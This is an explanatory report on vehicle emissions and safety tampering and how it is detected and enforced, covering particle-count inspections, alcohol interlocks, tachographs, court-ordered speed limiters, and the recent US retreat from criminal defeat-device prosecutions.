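A particle counter makes a missing filter easy to detect. The mechanic puts a hose into the tailpipe while the engine idles, and the counter shows the number of particles per cubic centimetre. With a warm engine and a working filter, the count is usually below 5,000, according to TNO (2020). The Dutch test fails a vehicle only above 1,000,000, so a filter that has become less effective can still pass. The counter measures the exhaust directly, so rewriting the engine software or sending the software false signals does not hide a missing filter.

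An owner could still refit a filter for the day of the test, but that would usually mean cutting open the housing and welding it shut again.

Belgium introduced particle counting on 1 July 2022. The Netherlands had planned to start on the same day but waited until January 2023 because the counters arrived late, as Staatscourant (2022) reports. Switzerland also started that January. Germany lacked enough approved instruments and began in July 2023, according to Auto Service Praxis' *So geht Partikelzählen* (2024).

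The equipment was fairly cheap for the number of vehicles it covers. About 6,000 Dutch garages bought a counter to test some 1.2 million vehicles, according to DieselNet's *PN-PTI testing starts in more European countries* (2023). DieselNet's *Netherlands adopts new PTI test for DPF inspections* (2021) estimated the price at €7,500 per counter. At that price, the counters would have cost about €45 million in total, or less than €40 per vehicle, and each can be used for more than one year.

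### How many vehicles failed

Before the new tests, the Dutch vehicle authority (RDW) examined about 400 cars and vans for TNO (2015) during its random checks of garages' work. Spreen and colleagues report that 5–7% had a missing or defective filter. The Swiss environment office (BAFU) expected 3–10% of diesel cars to have defective filters, though estimates ran as high as 20% (*Partikelanzahl-Messung bei Dieselfahrzeugen*).

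| Group | Test | Share that failed |
|---|---|---|
| 940,809 German Euro 6 and Euro VI diesels, 2023 | Fault codes alone | 0.72% |
| The same vehicles | Particle count | 3.4% |
| 1.6 million tests of Dutch vans, first two and a half years | Particle count | 3.9% |
| Ten-year-old cars, mainly in Flanders | Particle count | About 10% |

The German figures reported by Auto Service Praxis (2024) come closest to comparing the old and new methods. Inspectors failed 32,285 vehicles by counting particles, nearly five times as many as they would have failed on fault codes alone. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the improvement, because German inspectors had also been measuring smoke since 2018. The data come from testing organisations and the motor trade. The testing organisations' association wants particle counting extended to more vehicles, which would bring its members more work.

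Vroom and Vermeulen (2025), in *European Roadworthiness Package proposal review*, report about 63,000 failures in 1.6 million tests of vans in the Netherlands, a rate of 3.9%. The country has only about 1.05 million vans, so many must have been tested more than once, and the share of vans that failed at least once could be higher than 3.9%. Most failures involved vans more than about eight years old.

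The counter doesn't distinguish a missing filter from a cracked one, so none of these figures is a tampering rate. Wear clearly plays a part, since in Germany 4.7% of vehicles with more than 160,000 km failed, compared with 2.8% of those with up to 50,000 km. But a filter normally lasts 150,000–250,000 km, so wear probably doesn't explain most failures in the lower-mileage group. Those failures may instead come from early defects, damage from frequent short trips, or removed filters.

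Even if few vehicles fail, they can emit much of the pollution. Removing a filter multiplies particulate emissions by 25 to 100, according to *Excess Pollution from Vehicles* (2025), a review of 228 publications. If the 3.4% of German vehicles that failed were all that dirty, they would emit roughly half to three-quarters of the group's particulates. The true share is probably lower, since a cracked filter still catches some particulates.

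### Refitting, opting out and shopping around

Some evidence suggests that the new tests made owners replace filters. Belgium gave owners fourteen days to replace a broken or missing filter, but extended this to a year because replacements were in short supply. The shortage suggests that many owners were trying to comply, although a modest rise in demand could also have exhausted a small stock. Nobody seems to have counted how many of these owners had removed their filters. Failure rates for the same group of cars in successive years would help show whether owners were refitting filters, but the Dutch total combines all the years.

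Dutch owners of cars from 2016 or earlier could legally drive with a missing or defective filter if they reported it to RDW and paid a surcharge on their annual road tax. This made the filter optional for owners willing to pay. It probably also lowered the failure rate, because owners who expected to fail could deregister the filter before the test.

There is less evidence that owners seek out lenient test centres. DieselNet's *Belgium to adopt PTI-PN test for DPF inspections* (2021) quotes the Brussels mobility minister, Elke Van den Brandt, who said when Belgium's three regions agreed on a common test that acting together would prevent "car inspection shopping", but it gives no figures on how often this happened. In the Netherlands, the garage chain KwikFit writes that RDW has changed how garages report test results as part of its action against illegal online inspections. A particle counter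 makes no difference if a garage approves a car without testing it. RDW evidently considers fraudulent passes a problem, but their number is unknown.

### Extending the tests across the EU

In April 2025 the European Commission proposed EU-wide particle counting for newer diesels and a test for nitrogen oxides. Each country would also have to measure the exhaust of 30% of its vehicles remotely every year. Vroom and Vermeulen assessed the plan for the Dutch government.

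The proposed nitrogen oxide test for diesels is less convincing than the particle count. A mechanic would measure the exhaust at idle after a warm-up drive of at least five minutes. This can reveal a catalyst that someone has switched off completely, but a partly working one can pass. If the vehicle waits at the garage, the catalyst may cool and need another warm-up drive. Vroom and Vermeulen therefore think the test is better suited to roadside checks, where officers can use it immediately after plume chasing.

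Remote screening would need equipment besides plume-chasing cars. Measuring the Dutch target of about 3.4 million vehicles a year would take 137 such cars working full time. Sensors at one to seven fixed sites could measure as many vehicles, but each sensor measures a passing vehicle's exhaust for less than a second, and drivers who know the location can ease off the accelerator. Vroom and Vermeulen suggest using fixed sensors to find suspect vehicles and then confirming the findings with plume-chasing cars.

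Vehicles would need a follow-up test if they emitted more than twice the average for similar vehicles. In the Netherlands, Vroom and Vermeulen expect this to affect about 8% of those measured, or 272,000 vehicles a year. The proposal doesn't specify how to calculate the average. If each country used its own average, the rule would be most lenient where trucks are dirtiest. With the 2023 averages for Euro VI trucks, the threshold would be about 1,130 milligrams per kilowatt-hour in Germany and 2,350 in Czechia.

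The follow-up could take place at the roadside or at a test station within 15 days. An owner who had disabled the exhaust controls could restore them in that time, pass the test and then disable them again. A roadside test straight after the measurement would leave no time to restore them.

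## Devices that record and report on their owners

Owners can restore the exhaust controls before a scheduled test, but tampering between tests is harder to hide if a device keeps a log and somebody reads it. The best-studied example is the alcohol ignition interlock, a breath tester connected to a car's ignition. American courts require it for some convicted drink-drivers or offer it as an alternative to a suspended licence. The Community Guide's *Ignition Interlocks Recommended to Prevent Impaired Driving Re-Arrests*, published by a US public health programme, gives the usual term as 6 to 24 months. The car will not start if the driver's blood alcohol is above a set level, usually 0.02 to 0.04 grams per decilitre, compared with the American legal limit of 0.08.

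Engineers showed the US Department of Transportation a car with an alcohol interlock in 1970, but widespread use began only in the 1990s. Voas (2014), in *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology*, attributes the delay to tampering. Unlike a breath tester kept by the police, an interlock is installed in the car of someone with a reason to defeat it, and ways to prevent or at least reveal tampering took years to develop.

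A sober friend could blow into an alcohol interlock to start the car, so the device requires more tests at random intervals during the drive. *Drink Driving as the Commonest Drug Driving* describes interlocks that give the driver a set time to stop somewhere safe and provide a sample before the engine turns off. A sober passenger could take those tests as well, so newer devices photograph the person blowing. The device logs every breath test and engine start, and a start without a test suggests that someone has bypassed it. The provider collects the log and looks for signs of tampering at regular service visits, which were monthly for early models. By 2014 some providers were sending the data to the authorities daily or in real time.

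### Fewer re-arrests, but only while the device is fitted

Re-arrests for drink-driving fall by about two-thirds while the interlock is in the car. The Community Guide's reviewers found a median reduction of 67% across 15 studies, compared with similar offenders who mostly had suspended licences instead. Voas cites two other analyses that found a reduction of about 64%.

Few of these studies assigned drivers at random. Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy (2004) included only one randomised trial in their review, *Alcohol ignition interlock programmes for reducing drink driving recidivism*, and called for more to rule out selection bias. Drivers who accept an interlock may be more careful than those who refuse it, and would then have fewer re-arrests even if the device did nothing.

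The results after removal suggest that this bias is fairly small. *Effectiveness of ignition interlocks for preventing alcohol-impaired driving and alcohol-related crashes* (2011), the full review behind the 67% figure, found that re-arrest rates returned to about the level of the comparison groups once the interlocks were removed. If the interlock users had been more careful drivers to begin with, their rates should have stayed lower. The benefit therefore ends when the device is removed, although a British report summarised in Road Safety Support's *Alcohol interlocks will tackle drink* found that it can last longer when drivers also take a rehabilitation course.

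There is less evidence on crashes. Three studies in the 2011 review suggest that alcohol-related crashes fall while interlocks are fitted. *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a later review, cites a comparison of US states. In that comparison, states that required interlocks for all convicted drink-drivers had 26% fewer drivers over the limit in fatal crashes than states with no such law. Interlocks alone are unlikely to explain a difference that large. Convicted drivers would have to make up about 40% of all drunk drivers in fatal crashes, even if every one of them complied and the device prevented 64% of their fatal drunk driving. The laws may also have deterred other people, or the states may have differed in other ways.

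### Most offenders never install one

Voas cites an estimate that only about 20% of American offenders had an interlock installed in 2013. In an analysis of 17 studies, the median share of offenders who took part was 13%, with a range from under 1% to 64%. Many offenders prefer a suspended licence to an interlock because they can ignore the suspension. Up to 80% of suspended drivers keep driving, and police need a reason to stop a car before they can check the driver's licence.

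If 20% of offenders installed an interlock and re-arrests among them fell by 64%, re-arrests among all offenders would fall by about 13%. An interlock that prevented every re-arrest among its users would raise that reduction to 20%, but doubling participation with the existing device would raise it to 26%. Getting more drivers to install the device is therefore a more promising way to improve these programmes than tamper-proofing it. Two studies found that many more offenders installed one when the alternative was jail or home confinement. However, a court can't order an interlock for a car the offender doesn't own, and many offenders drive cars registered to someone else.

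### Driving another car is easier than tampering

Interlock users can also avoid the device by driving a different car. In a sample of drivers with interlocks in New Mexico, 1.9% were re-arrested for drink-driving in a car without one. These drivers made up 76% of all re-arrests, so about 0.6% of the sample were re-arrested in a car that had the device.

That 0.6% isn't the tampering rate, because most drunk journeys don't end in an arrest. Voas considers tampering a lesser problem than drivers using other cars. Drivers have cut the device's power or used a balloon to supply the air, but he writes that the device detects or defeats most such attempts. He gives no tampering rate, and a reliable one is hard to find.

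Some people tamper with a related device, an ankle monitor that detects alcohol through the skin. *Acceptability and Feasibility of Wearable Transdermal Alcohol Sensors*, a review, reports two studies of people in treatment for alcohol problems, in which researchers confirmed tampering on 105 of 5,017 monitored days and 139 of 6,950, about 2% in each. About half of the days with tampering coincided with drinking. On the others, people had moved the monitor because it was uncomfortable.

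The rate of tampering per person can be much higher than the rate per day. The first study followed 66 participants for an average of 76 days each. The 105 days could have come from a handful of people who tampered often or from most of the group tampering once or twice. Convicted drivers may also behave differently from patients, who have less to lose if the monitor detects a drink.

### The tachograph

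Trucks in the European Union have to carry a tachograph, which records working and resting time. It doesn't stop a tired driver from continuing, so the limit on driving hours depends entirely on the record. British examiners also used tachographs to check speed limiters.

The EU's 2014 tachograph regulation gives several parties a role in protecting the tachograph's record. Only approved workshops may install or repair the device. They seal it afterwards and must inspect it at least every two years. Because a dishonest workshop could undermine the system, national authorities must audit the workshops and make unannounced checks on at least a tenth of them each year. Each driver inserts a personal card, and haulage companies must regularly copy the data from both the cards and the tachograph. Since the end of 2024, drivers have had to be able to show inspectors their records for the current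 day and the previous 56 days.

A common way to falsify the record is to interfere with the gearbox's motion sensor, for example with a magnet, so that the tachograph records rest while the truck is moving. More elaborate methods use altered sensors or software that the driver can switch on and off. Drivers may also use someone else's card, much as an interlock user might ask a friend to blow into the device. To detect false motion signals, newer tachographs compare the sensor's signal with an independent source, such as satellite positioning, and record any conflict.

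The "smart" tachograph, compulsory in newly registered trucks since June 2019, lets officers query it by short-range radio as the truck passes. It reports faults, power interruptions, attempted security breaches and driving without a valid card. A second version, required in new trucks since August 2023, also records border crossings automatically. Older devices in trucks working internationally had to be replaced by August 2025, and vans above 2.5 tonnes in international transport have needed the second version since July 2026.

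Officers may not issue a fine based on the radio message alone. They use it to decide which trucks to stop, and must delete the data within three hours unless it points to possible tampering or misuse. Targeting stops this way saves them from stopping many trucks with nothing wrong, but it means the trucks they inspect don't represent all trucks. A reliable tampering rate for all trucks is hard to find, so the evidence that tachographs work is much weaker than the evidence for interlocks.

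### Speed limiters for convicted speeders

Several American states are now adapting the interlock model to speeding, with a device their laws call intelligent speed assistance. It uses satellite positioning and a map to find the local speed limit and stops the car from accelerating past it. Unlike a truck's limiter, it can hold a driver to 25 mph on a residential street.

Virginia's speed limiter law took effect on 1 July 2026. Judges may order a limiter for reckless driving, which includes going 20 mph over the limit or above 85 mph (Boleman, 2026, *Virginia enacts first-of-its-kind speed limiter program for reckless drivers*). They must order one for anyone convicted of driving faster than 100 mph, for between 60 days and six months. Street racers can be required to use one for up to two years. The agency that runs Virginia's interlock programme also runs this one.

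The Code of Virginia section *Establishment of Intelligent Speed Assistance Program; penalty* requires the speed-limiting device to record every attempt to tamper with it. The provider must be able to deliver the log to the state within 24 hours of collecting it. Drivers in the program must fit a device to every vehicle they own and may not drive any vehicle without one. Tampering can bring up to 12 months in jail and a fine of up to $2,500, according to WTOP's *Virginia will be 1st state to order reckless drivers to install speed-limiting* (2025).

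Most of the other programmes have yet to start.

| Place | Drivers covered | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia | Reckless drivers and street racers | In force since July 2026 |
| Washington, D.C. | Drivers convicted of aggravated reckless driving | Pilot began in October 2025 |
| Maryland | Drivers with a history of extreme or repeated speeding | Law in force since October 2026, pilot due by October 2027 |
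| New York City | Drivers with at least 16 school-zone speed-camera violations in 12 months | Authorised in May 2026, city setting up a pilot |
| Illinois | Drivers with two convictions in 12 months for going at least 26 mph over the limit | Starts in January 2028 |
| Washington State | Drivers convicted of excessive speeding or reckless driving | Starts in January 2029 |

The Washington, D.C., date comes from BGR's *Multiple US States Are Considering Mandating Speed-Limiting Devices* and the Maryland timetable from Families for Safe Streets' *Maryland Enacts Landmark "Stop Super Speeders" Law to Prevent Deadly Crashes*. Boleman reports that Georgia's governor vetoed the bill there, though some news reports also list the state.

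*States Are Forcing Speed-Limiter Devices on 'Super Speeders'* (Hurd, 2026) reports that about 100 Virginia drivers had received the device by early November, and that one had already got into trouble for trying to tamper with it. Even if the device detected every attempt, one case in 100 would be compatible with a true tampering rate from nearly zero to about 5%. The programme was also only four months old, so most drivers had had little time to look for a way around the device.

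The main evidence that the devices reduce speeding comes from a trial in New York City's own fleet, which Yahoodik, Epstein and colleagues (2024) evaluated in *New York City Intelligent Speed Assistance Pilot Evaluation Analysis and Findings*. The Illinois law cites a 64% reduction in speeding in that fleet. But the city wanted the limiters in its vehicles. A convicted speeder who owns the car has more opportunity and more reason to tamper with the device. No published results yet show whether the court-ordered devices reduce speeding or crashes.

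Early experience suggests that drivers may accept these limiters more readily than interlocks. Hurd reports that Virginia offenders who can choose tend to prefer the limiter to a licence that only lets them drive to work. The limiter lets a driver go anywhere and, unlike an interlock, doesn't require the driver to blow into it.

Illinois may find it harder to get drivers to take part. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *HB4948*, a first licence suspension lasts 12 months, but drivers can end it after six months without a violation if they install a limiter. Those who ignore the suspension and keep driving have little reason to install one. From the second suspension onwards, the licence stays suspended until the driver completes a period with the device, but a driver who expects never to be stopped can still ignore this stricter rule.

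New York's law acts on the car's registration instead of the driver's licence. If the driver doesn't install the device, the state can revoke the registration, and it can refuse to transfer a car to a new owner if it suspects an attempt to avoid the requirement. Streetsblog NYC's *State Lawmakers Pass Gov. Hochul's 'Stop Super Speeders' Proposal* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether a police officer who stops one of these drivers will know that the car should have a limiter. Virginia avoids this by issuing a restricted licence that shows the driver is in the programme.

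### Euro 7 monitors every new car

The EU's Euro 7 law requires similar monitoring in vehicles whose owners have done nothing wrong. Manufacturers must protect vehicles against tampering and fit an on-board system that checks exhaust emissions during normal driving, stores a record when they are too high and can send that record to equipment outside the vehicle. A separate system warns the driver about excess emissions and is meant to enforce repairs.

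Under the 2024 law, these duties began on 29 November 2026 for new types of cars and vans, and extend to all new cars and vans a year later. Trucks and buses follow in the same two steps, in May 2028 and May 2029. There are no results from the road yet.

On-board monitoring should catch an owner who removes a catalyst and leaves the software alone. Rewritten software is a more serious problem because the vehicle's own computers produce the record. A tamperer who controls them could make the emissions look clean, just as sellers of removal software already hide fault codes. An interlock is less exposed because a separate company supplies and services it, and a tachograph because it is a sealed unit that only approved workshops may open. Euro 7's record will be more trustworthy if inspectors compare it with an independent measurement, such as a particle count or plume chasing.

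### Why some logs deter tampering

A log deters tampering by raising the chance of being caught. In the earlier example of a truck owner who stops buying AdBlue, the expected penalty was €500 and had to reach €3,500 to remove the profit. A log that exposed 90% of tampering would raise the expected penalty to €4,500 without a larger fine.

A log adds little to the chance of being caught unless someone reads it and acts on it. Interlock providers check the odometer at service visits and report drivers who have covered suspiciously few miles, since they may be using another car. Voas found it unclear whether the authorities act on those reports.

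Tampering is also easier to detect when the authorities know in advance who should have the device. Virginia has a list of its participants and can ask why one of them has stopped sending data, whereas Dutch police have no list of tuned e-bikes and must first notice one on the street.

A short term probably makes tampering less attractive too. A driver who needs a limiter for six months has little time to recover the cost of defeating it, and a few hundred such drivers are a small market for anyone selling ways to defeat it. By contrast, every truck needs a tachograph throughout its working life, which gives sellers many customers and time to develop new methods.

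Penalties can follow faster if they don't require a trial. Illinois can add 90 days to a driver's time in the programme once the state determines that a violation occurred. The American Association of Motor Vehicle Administrators' *Model Intelligent Speed Assistance Act* (2026) would add 12 months, but only after a conviction for tampering. Neither approach has been in use long enough to show which deters more drivers.

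These features usually come together, so the studies can't separate their effects. The best evidence is for the effect of keeping the device in place, because interlock research shows that re-arrests rise again after removal. The importance of quick penalties is more of a reasonable inference.

### Money, privacy and fairness

Someone has to pay for the device, its installation and the people who read its log. Streetsblog NYC puts the cost of an installed speed limiter at up to about $1,500, though most programmes let drivers rent one. At that price, limiters for the roughly 15,000 drivers New York's programme might cover would cost about $22.5 million. Illinois will charge up to $30 a month for the permit, on top of the cost of the device. Virginia, Illinois and New York all help people who can't afford to pay.

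Cost is one reason to restrict such devices to the worst offenders, but a narrow programme leaves out many dangerous drivers. New York's original bill would have applied to drivers with six speed or red-light camera tickets in a year, about 150,000 statewide. Lawmakers raised the threshold to 16 speeding tickets, which cut the number to fewer than 18,000, and then limited the programme to New York City.

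A speed limiter also records where and when a person drives. During the New York debate, lawmakers raised concerns about privacy and due process, while several municipalities were reconsidering licence-plate readers because immigration authorities had access to the data. The final law requires encryption, bans the sale of limiter data and bars its use in court except to check compliance. Drivers can contest an order in court, which matters because a speed camera identifies the car but not who was driving.

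The map can be wrong as well. Some Virginia users said the device placed them on a neighbouring road, and Hurd describes a car on a 65 mph highway being held to the 35 mph limit of a street beside it. The driver can override the limit, but only by 5 mph for 30 seconds, and only twice each time the car is started. Companies that fitted limiters to their own fleets reported similar trouble with map accuracy in *Intelligent speed assistance in fleet management*, from IIHS, an American insurers' safety institute. Their drivers also worried at first about privacy and loss of control, though most fleet managers said acceptance grew with experience.

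Stronger privacy rules can make tampering harder to prove. Illinois tells providers to delete speed, location and tampering data after 30 days unless the state sets another period. If an inspector finds a suspicious modification three months later, the records that could show when it began may be gone. The association's model law lets providers keep the data for the whole programme, which preserves that evidence but leaves a year or more of a driver's movements in a company's files.

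## Action against sellers, and limits ended by politics

US federal enforcement concentrated on the companies that make, sell and fit defeat devices. The government had no list of altered diesel pickups comparable to Virginia's list of convicted speeders, and GAO had concluded in 1979 that pursuing individual motorists would take too many staff. Stopping one seller can prevent thousands of alterations, and a company's invoices are easier to find than a changed setting in a truck. EPA's tampering policy of November 2020 sets out this focus on companies and service shops, according to *Freedom to Fix* (2026) by the law firm Arnold & Porter.

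EPA made defeat devices a national enforcement priority for fiscal years 2020 to 2023. It concluded 172 civil cases in that time, with penalties of $55.5 million, or about $320,000 per case, according to EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative*. Seventeen criminal cases led to $5.6 million in penalties and a combined 54 months in prison. The agency left much of the work of reducing demand to the states.

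### Rudy's Performance Parts

Rudy's, a car parts company in North Carolina, sold a popular delete tuner made by another company. When that company stopped production, Rudy's hired a software technician to convert other tuners into imitations, beginning in July 2015. The technician stopped in December 2016, so Rudy's bought a laptop with the conversion software for $850,000 and made the imitations itself until July 2018. It sold about 43,900 of them for about $33 million, according to the Justice Department's *North Carolina Auto Parts Seller and Its Owner to Pay $10M*.

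At that average price of about $750, the first 1,130 or so tuners brought in as much as the laptop cost. Demand continued after the original maker left the market, and Rudy's could afford to spend heavily to meet it. In a civil lawsuit, the government alleged that between 2014 and mid-2019 Rudy's sold more than 250,000 products for removing or disabling emission controls.

In 2024 Rudy's and its owner, Aaron Rudolf, agreed to pay $10 million. The company's criminal fine was $2.4 million and Rudolf's was $600,000. The remaining $7 million was a civil penalty, which the government based on what they could afford. The proposed civil settlement also barred them from making or selling defeat devices and from investing in companies that do.

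Even spread over the imitation tuners alone, the full $10 million comes to about $230 per tuner, less than a third of the price. Revenue isn't profit, so this doesn't prove that the business was profitable. But a seller who expected only a fine of this size might still have gone ahead. Losing the business or going to prison would be a stronger deterrent.

### No count of sales after 2019

There is no good evidence on whether the initiative reduced sales or tampering. EPA reports significant progress in cutting pollution, but the results it lists are cases, penalties and training sessions. DieselNet's *US DOJ will no longer pursue criminal charges* (2026) notes that the agency's page has no enforcement details for 2024 and 2025. EPA's estimate of about 550,000 altered pickups ends in 2019. An updated estimate would be the obvious test, but the agency does not appear to have published one.

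Altered trucks were still common at one Wyoming garage after the initiative began. Federal agents searched Levi Krech's shop in 2022, and the government barred him from working on altered trucks during its investigation. He had to turn away about half his customers, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming U.S. Attorney Drops Diesel 'Delete' Case* (2025). One shop is a poor guide to the national rate, but his account points to a limit of this kind of enforcement. Even if all sales had stopped in 2020, trucks already altered would have stayed on the road until someone repaired or scrapped them.

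### A pardon, then an order to drop the criminal cases

Troy Lake's company, Elite Diesel Service, disabled the on-board diagnostics of at least 344 heavy trucks between 2017 and 2020. Other garages and fleets had disabled the exhaust controls and hired Lake to keep the trucks from detecting it, as Roberts and Lockridge (2026) explain in *Justice Department Pulls Back on Criminal Prosecution of Diesel Emissions Deletes*. Lake pleaded guilty in 2024 and served seven months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in November 2025 at the urging of Cynthia Lummis, a Republican senator from Wyoming. She called the case a "weaponized" prosecution by the Biden administration but cited no evidence, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. EPA had already made defeat devices a priority during Trump's first term.

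On 21 January 2026 Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, ordered prosecutors to drop their pending criminal cases over defeat devices and bring no new ones. CBS News reported that the order could affect more than a dozen cases and more than 20 investigations. Prosecutors had brought several of those cases in 2025, under the same administration.

Blanche's reasoning came from an appeal by Tracy Coiteux, co-owner of a repair shop in Washington State. A jury had convicted her under a clause of the Clean Air Act that protects any "monitoring device or method required to be maintained or followed". Coiteux argued that the Act requires manufacturers to install on-board diagnostics but does not require anyone to maintain them. She also argued that "monitoring device" meant the instruments that measure pollution from factories and power stations, and that the government had treated vehicle tampering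 as a civil matter for nearly three decades.

Arnold & Porter's *Ninth Circuit to Review Felony Conviction for Vehicle Emissions Tampering* (2025) adds that the government's reading would, oddly, make it a felony to rewrite the software that reports a missing catalyst but only a civil violation to remove the catalyst. Such a rule could make sense, since the law often punishes concealment severely and some states must check on-board diagnostics when they inspect vehicles. But that doesn't settle what "required to be maintained" means.

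Career lawyers at EPA thought the clause did apply. In an internal memo seen by CBS News, they found "multiple respects" in which the law requires owners or others to maintain these systems. They argued that Congress wanted vehicles to meet emission limits in everyday use as well as when new. Coiteux's trial judge had accepted the government's reading, and federal district courts in Missouri and Virginia had followed.

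The appeals court never decided the question. In January 2026 the government asked it to return the case to the trial court so that prosecutors could drop the charges, and it agreed, according to *United States v Coiteux et al*, a case summary from NACDL, an association of defence lawyers. On 2 March the trial judge dismissed all 12 counts against Coiteux and barred prosecutors from bringing them again. Andy Mergen, a former Justice Department appeals lawyer, told CBS News that Blanche's memo was "essentially a confession of error" and questioned whether the department had applied its usual rigour.

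Since the wording of the Act hasn't changed, a later administration could resume such prosecutions. The order also doesn't protect everyone now. Less than a month after the order, another appeals court upheld a tampering conviction, according to the National Law Review. That defendant had not challenged the conviction under the Clean Air Act and also faced unrelated charges.

The retreat extended to cases that had already ended. In March 2026 a court ended Rudy's probation early and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, after an unopposed request from its lawyers at Sidley. In July Trump pardoned Rudolf and eight others, describing their offence as "fixing their car". Tim Clancy, whose logistics company tampered with at least 13 of its own trucks, comes closest to that description. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) reports that most of the others had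 sold or installed defeat devices for customers, sometimes thousands of them.

### What is still illegal

Removing or disabling emission controls is still a civil violation. Roberts and Lockridge write that penalties can reach tens of thousands of dollars per vehicle and that California and some other states enforce their own rules aggressively. But for tampering itself, the maximum federal penalty is ten times higher for a manufacturer or dealer than for anyone else, including an independent mechanic. The January order therefore removed the most serious federal threat many small shops faced.

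The Justice Department said it would still pursue civil cases "when appropriate". In July 2026 it dropped a five-year-old lawsuit against EZ Lynk, a maker of diesel tuners, according to Pickup Truck Talk's *DOJ Drops EZ Lynk Diesel Tuner Lawsuit After 5-Year Legal Fight* (2026). EZ Lynk says its product lets owners and independent garages diagnose faults and install manufacturers' updates without going to a dealer. One dropped lawsuit doesn't mean civil enforcement has ended, but it is hard to know how much is left without recent case totals.

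Arnold & Porter conclude that Trump's "Freedom to Fix" memorandum of June 2026 and EPA's first guidance under it add little to a policy that has allowed legitimate repairs since 1974. The White House memorandum, *Lowering the Cost of Living by Promoting the Freedom to Fix*, tells EPA to consider giving low priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore a vehicle "to its original configuration". That description does not fit an owner who removes a particulate filter, because the filter is part of the original configuration.

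Congress has not legalised tampering either. Lummis championed a bill to stop the federal government from requiring emission controls on vehicles, but it "went nowhere", according to Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won't pursue jail time for diesel deleting*. In May 2026 a House committee backed H.R. 7389, which would write into law a 2014 agreement that gives independent garages the repair information dealers get. Parts suppliers prefer a rival bill, the REPAIR Act. Both bills concern access to repairs, so an owner can support either without wanting emission controls removed.

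### Trucks that slow to 5 mph

The owners' strongest complaint is that exhaust controls can disable a truck whose owner has done everything right. American diesels lose power when they run out of AdBlue (called diesel exhaust fluid in the US) or develop a fault in the system. A vehicle could slow to 5 mph within four hours of running out, according to School Transportation News' *Engine Truck Manufacturers Support EPA Easing Derate of SCR Diesel Emissions Controls*. A faulty sensor could also cut power when the tank was full of good fluid.

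EPA responded to these false alarms by demanding data from 14 manufacturers. In March 2026, it told them they could remove the sensors that check fluid quality and rely on nitrogen oxide sensors instead. Some failures were the manufacturer's fault. Cummins recalled engines from 2010 to 2015 because their catalysts degraded faster than expected.

A breakdown can cost far more than the repair. A haulier may lose a delivery and a farmer may lose a day of harvest, and a slow truck on a fast road is a hazard. Owners could not always make the repair themselves, because manufacturers had used the Clean Air Act to justify restricting access to tools and software. EPA told manufacturers in February 2026 that they could no longer do so. Several of the pardoned mechanics said they had been helping people who couldn't afford to fix their emission controls. Those owners had to pay for clean air that mostly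 benefited others.

This is a better case for reliable sensors, open repair tools and more time before a power cut than for removing the controls altogether. EPA's sales records suggest that many American owners altered pickups too new to need expensive repairs. Besides sympathy for owners, the sellers had a financial motive. According to prosecutors, the company of Jonathan Achtemeier, one of the pardoned mechanics, made $5 million in gross profit from this work between 2018 and 2021.

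EPA began in August 2025 by calling on manufacturers to soften the power cuts on existing vehicles, so that drivers would have more time before they take effect. Daimler's American truck division started updating about 330,000 trucks in February 2026, as Lockridge (2026) reports in *DTNA Software Update Gives Truckers More Time Before DEF Derates Take Effect*.

In July 2026, the agency proposed to abolish these power cuts on new vehicles and rely on warning lights and sounds instead. Manufacturers could keep the existing system through model year 2028, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman. The agency is also considering whether to let manufacturers change engines already in use (EPA, *Proposed Rule*, 2026). Fleets were still waiting for the final rule in mid-November (Clark, *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes*, 2026).

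Without power cuts, an owner could save money on AdBlue by letting the tank run dry and ignoring the warnings, with no need for an emulator or rewritten software. In the earlier example of a European truck, removal would then cost nothing instead of €1,000.

*Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), by the environmental group NRDC and seven other organisations, estimates the possible damage. If 2% of heavy road vehicles ran without diesel exhaust fluid, they would emit an extra 2.4–4.3 million tons of nitrogen oxides between 2027 and 2055 and cause 16,200–37,300 premature deaths. At 20%, the extra emissions would be about ten times as large. Both percentages are assumptions, and nobody knows how many owners would stop buying the fluid.

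Ending the power cuts could also prevent some tampering, since owners often tamper to avoid them. But a truck with an empty AdBlue tank emits about as much nitrogen oxide as one with a disabled catalyst. If, because of the change, one owner in a hundred decided not to tamper and two others stopped filling the tank, nitrogen oxide emissions would rise. Soot emissions might still fall, because a truck without AdBlue can keep its particulate filter.

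EPA says the whole proposal would keep nearly 90% of the nitrogen oxide reductions expected from the stricter 2023 standards. NRDC objects that the agency never estimated the extra emissions from ending the power cuts. If NRDC is right, the 90% figure depends on owners continuing to fill their tanks without the power cuts.

The agency also wants shorter emission warranties than the 2023 rule requires, which would make new trucks cheaper. According to Van Ness Feldman, the agency concedes that higher operating costs would offset much of the saving. More owners would have to pay for repairs themselves, which would give them a stronger reason to tamper.

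### The car that would not start

The United States had already abandoned a limiter that annoyed compliant owners. From August 1973, federal safety rules led manufacturers to fit nearly all new cars with a seat-belt interlock, which prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats fastened their belts. The rules allowed automatic protection such as airbags instead, but few cars had it.

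The interlock increased belt use in new cars. But it also registered shopping bags and dogs as unbelted passengers, and a fault could strand a driver who was wearing a belt. Some owners disconnected it or left the belts permanently fastened behind them. Congress received so many complaints that it banned the requirement in the Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments, which President Ford signed in October 1974. The law also barred regulators from requiring a seat-belt buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds.

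Americans later accepted a legal duty to wear seat belts. In 1984 New York passed the first state law requiring most adults to wear them, and nearly all other states followed. Belt use rose from about 14% in the early 1980s to about 90% today. This suggests that many people had objected less to the belt than to a car that wouldn't start without it, although attitudes to road safety also changed in the meantime, which weakens the comparison.

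### The American truck speed limiter

In 2016, two US transport agencies proposed requiring speed limiters on new trucks and buses above 26,000 pounds (11.8 tonnes). They considered limits of 60, 65 and 68 mph and estimated that a 65 mph limit would save 63 to 214 lives a year. The proposal stalled until one of the agencies revived it in 2022. Both agencies withdrew it in July 2025, citing policy and safety concerns and data gaps that left its costs and benefits uncertain.

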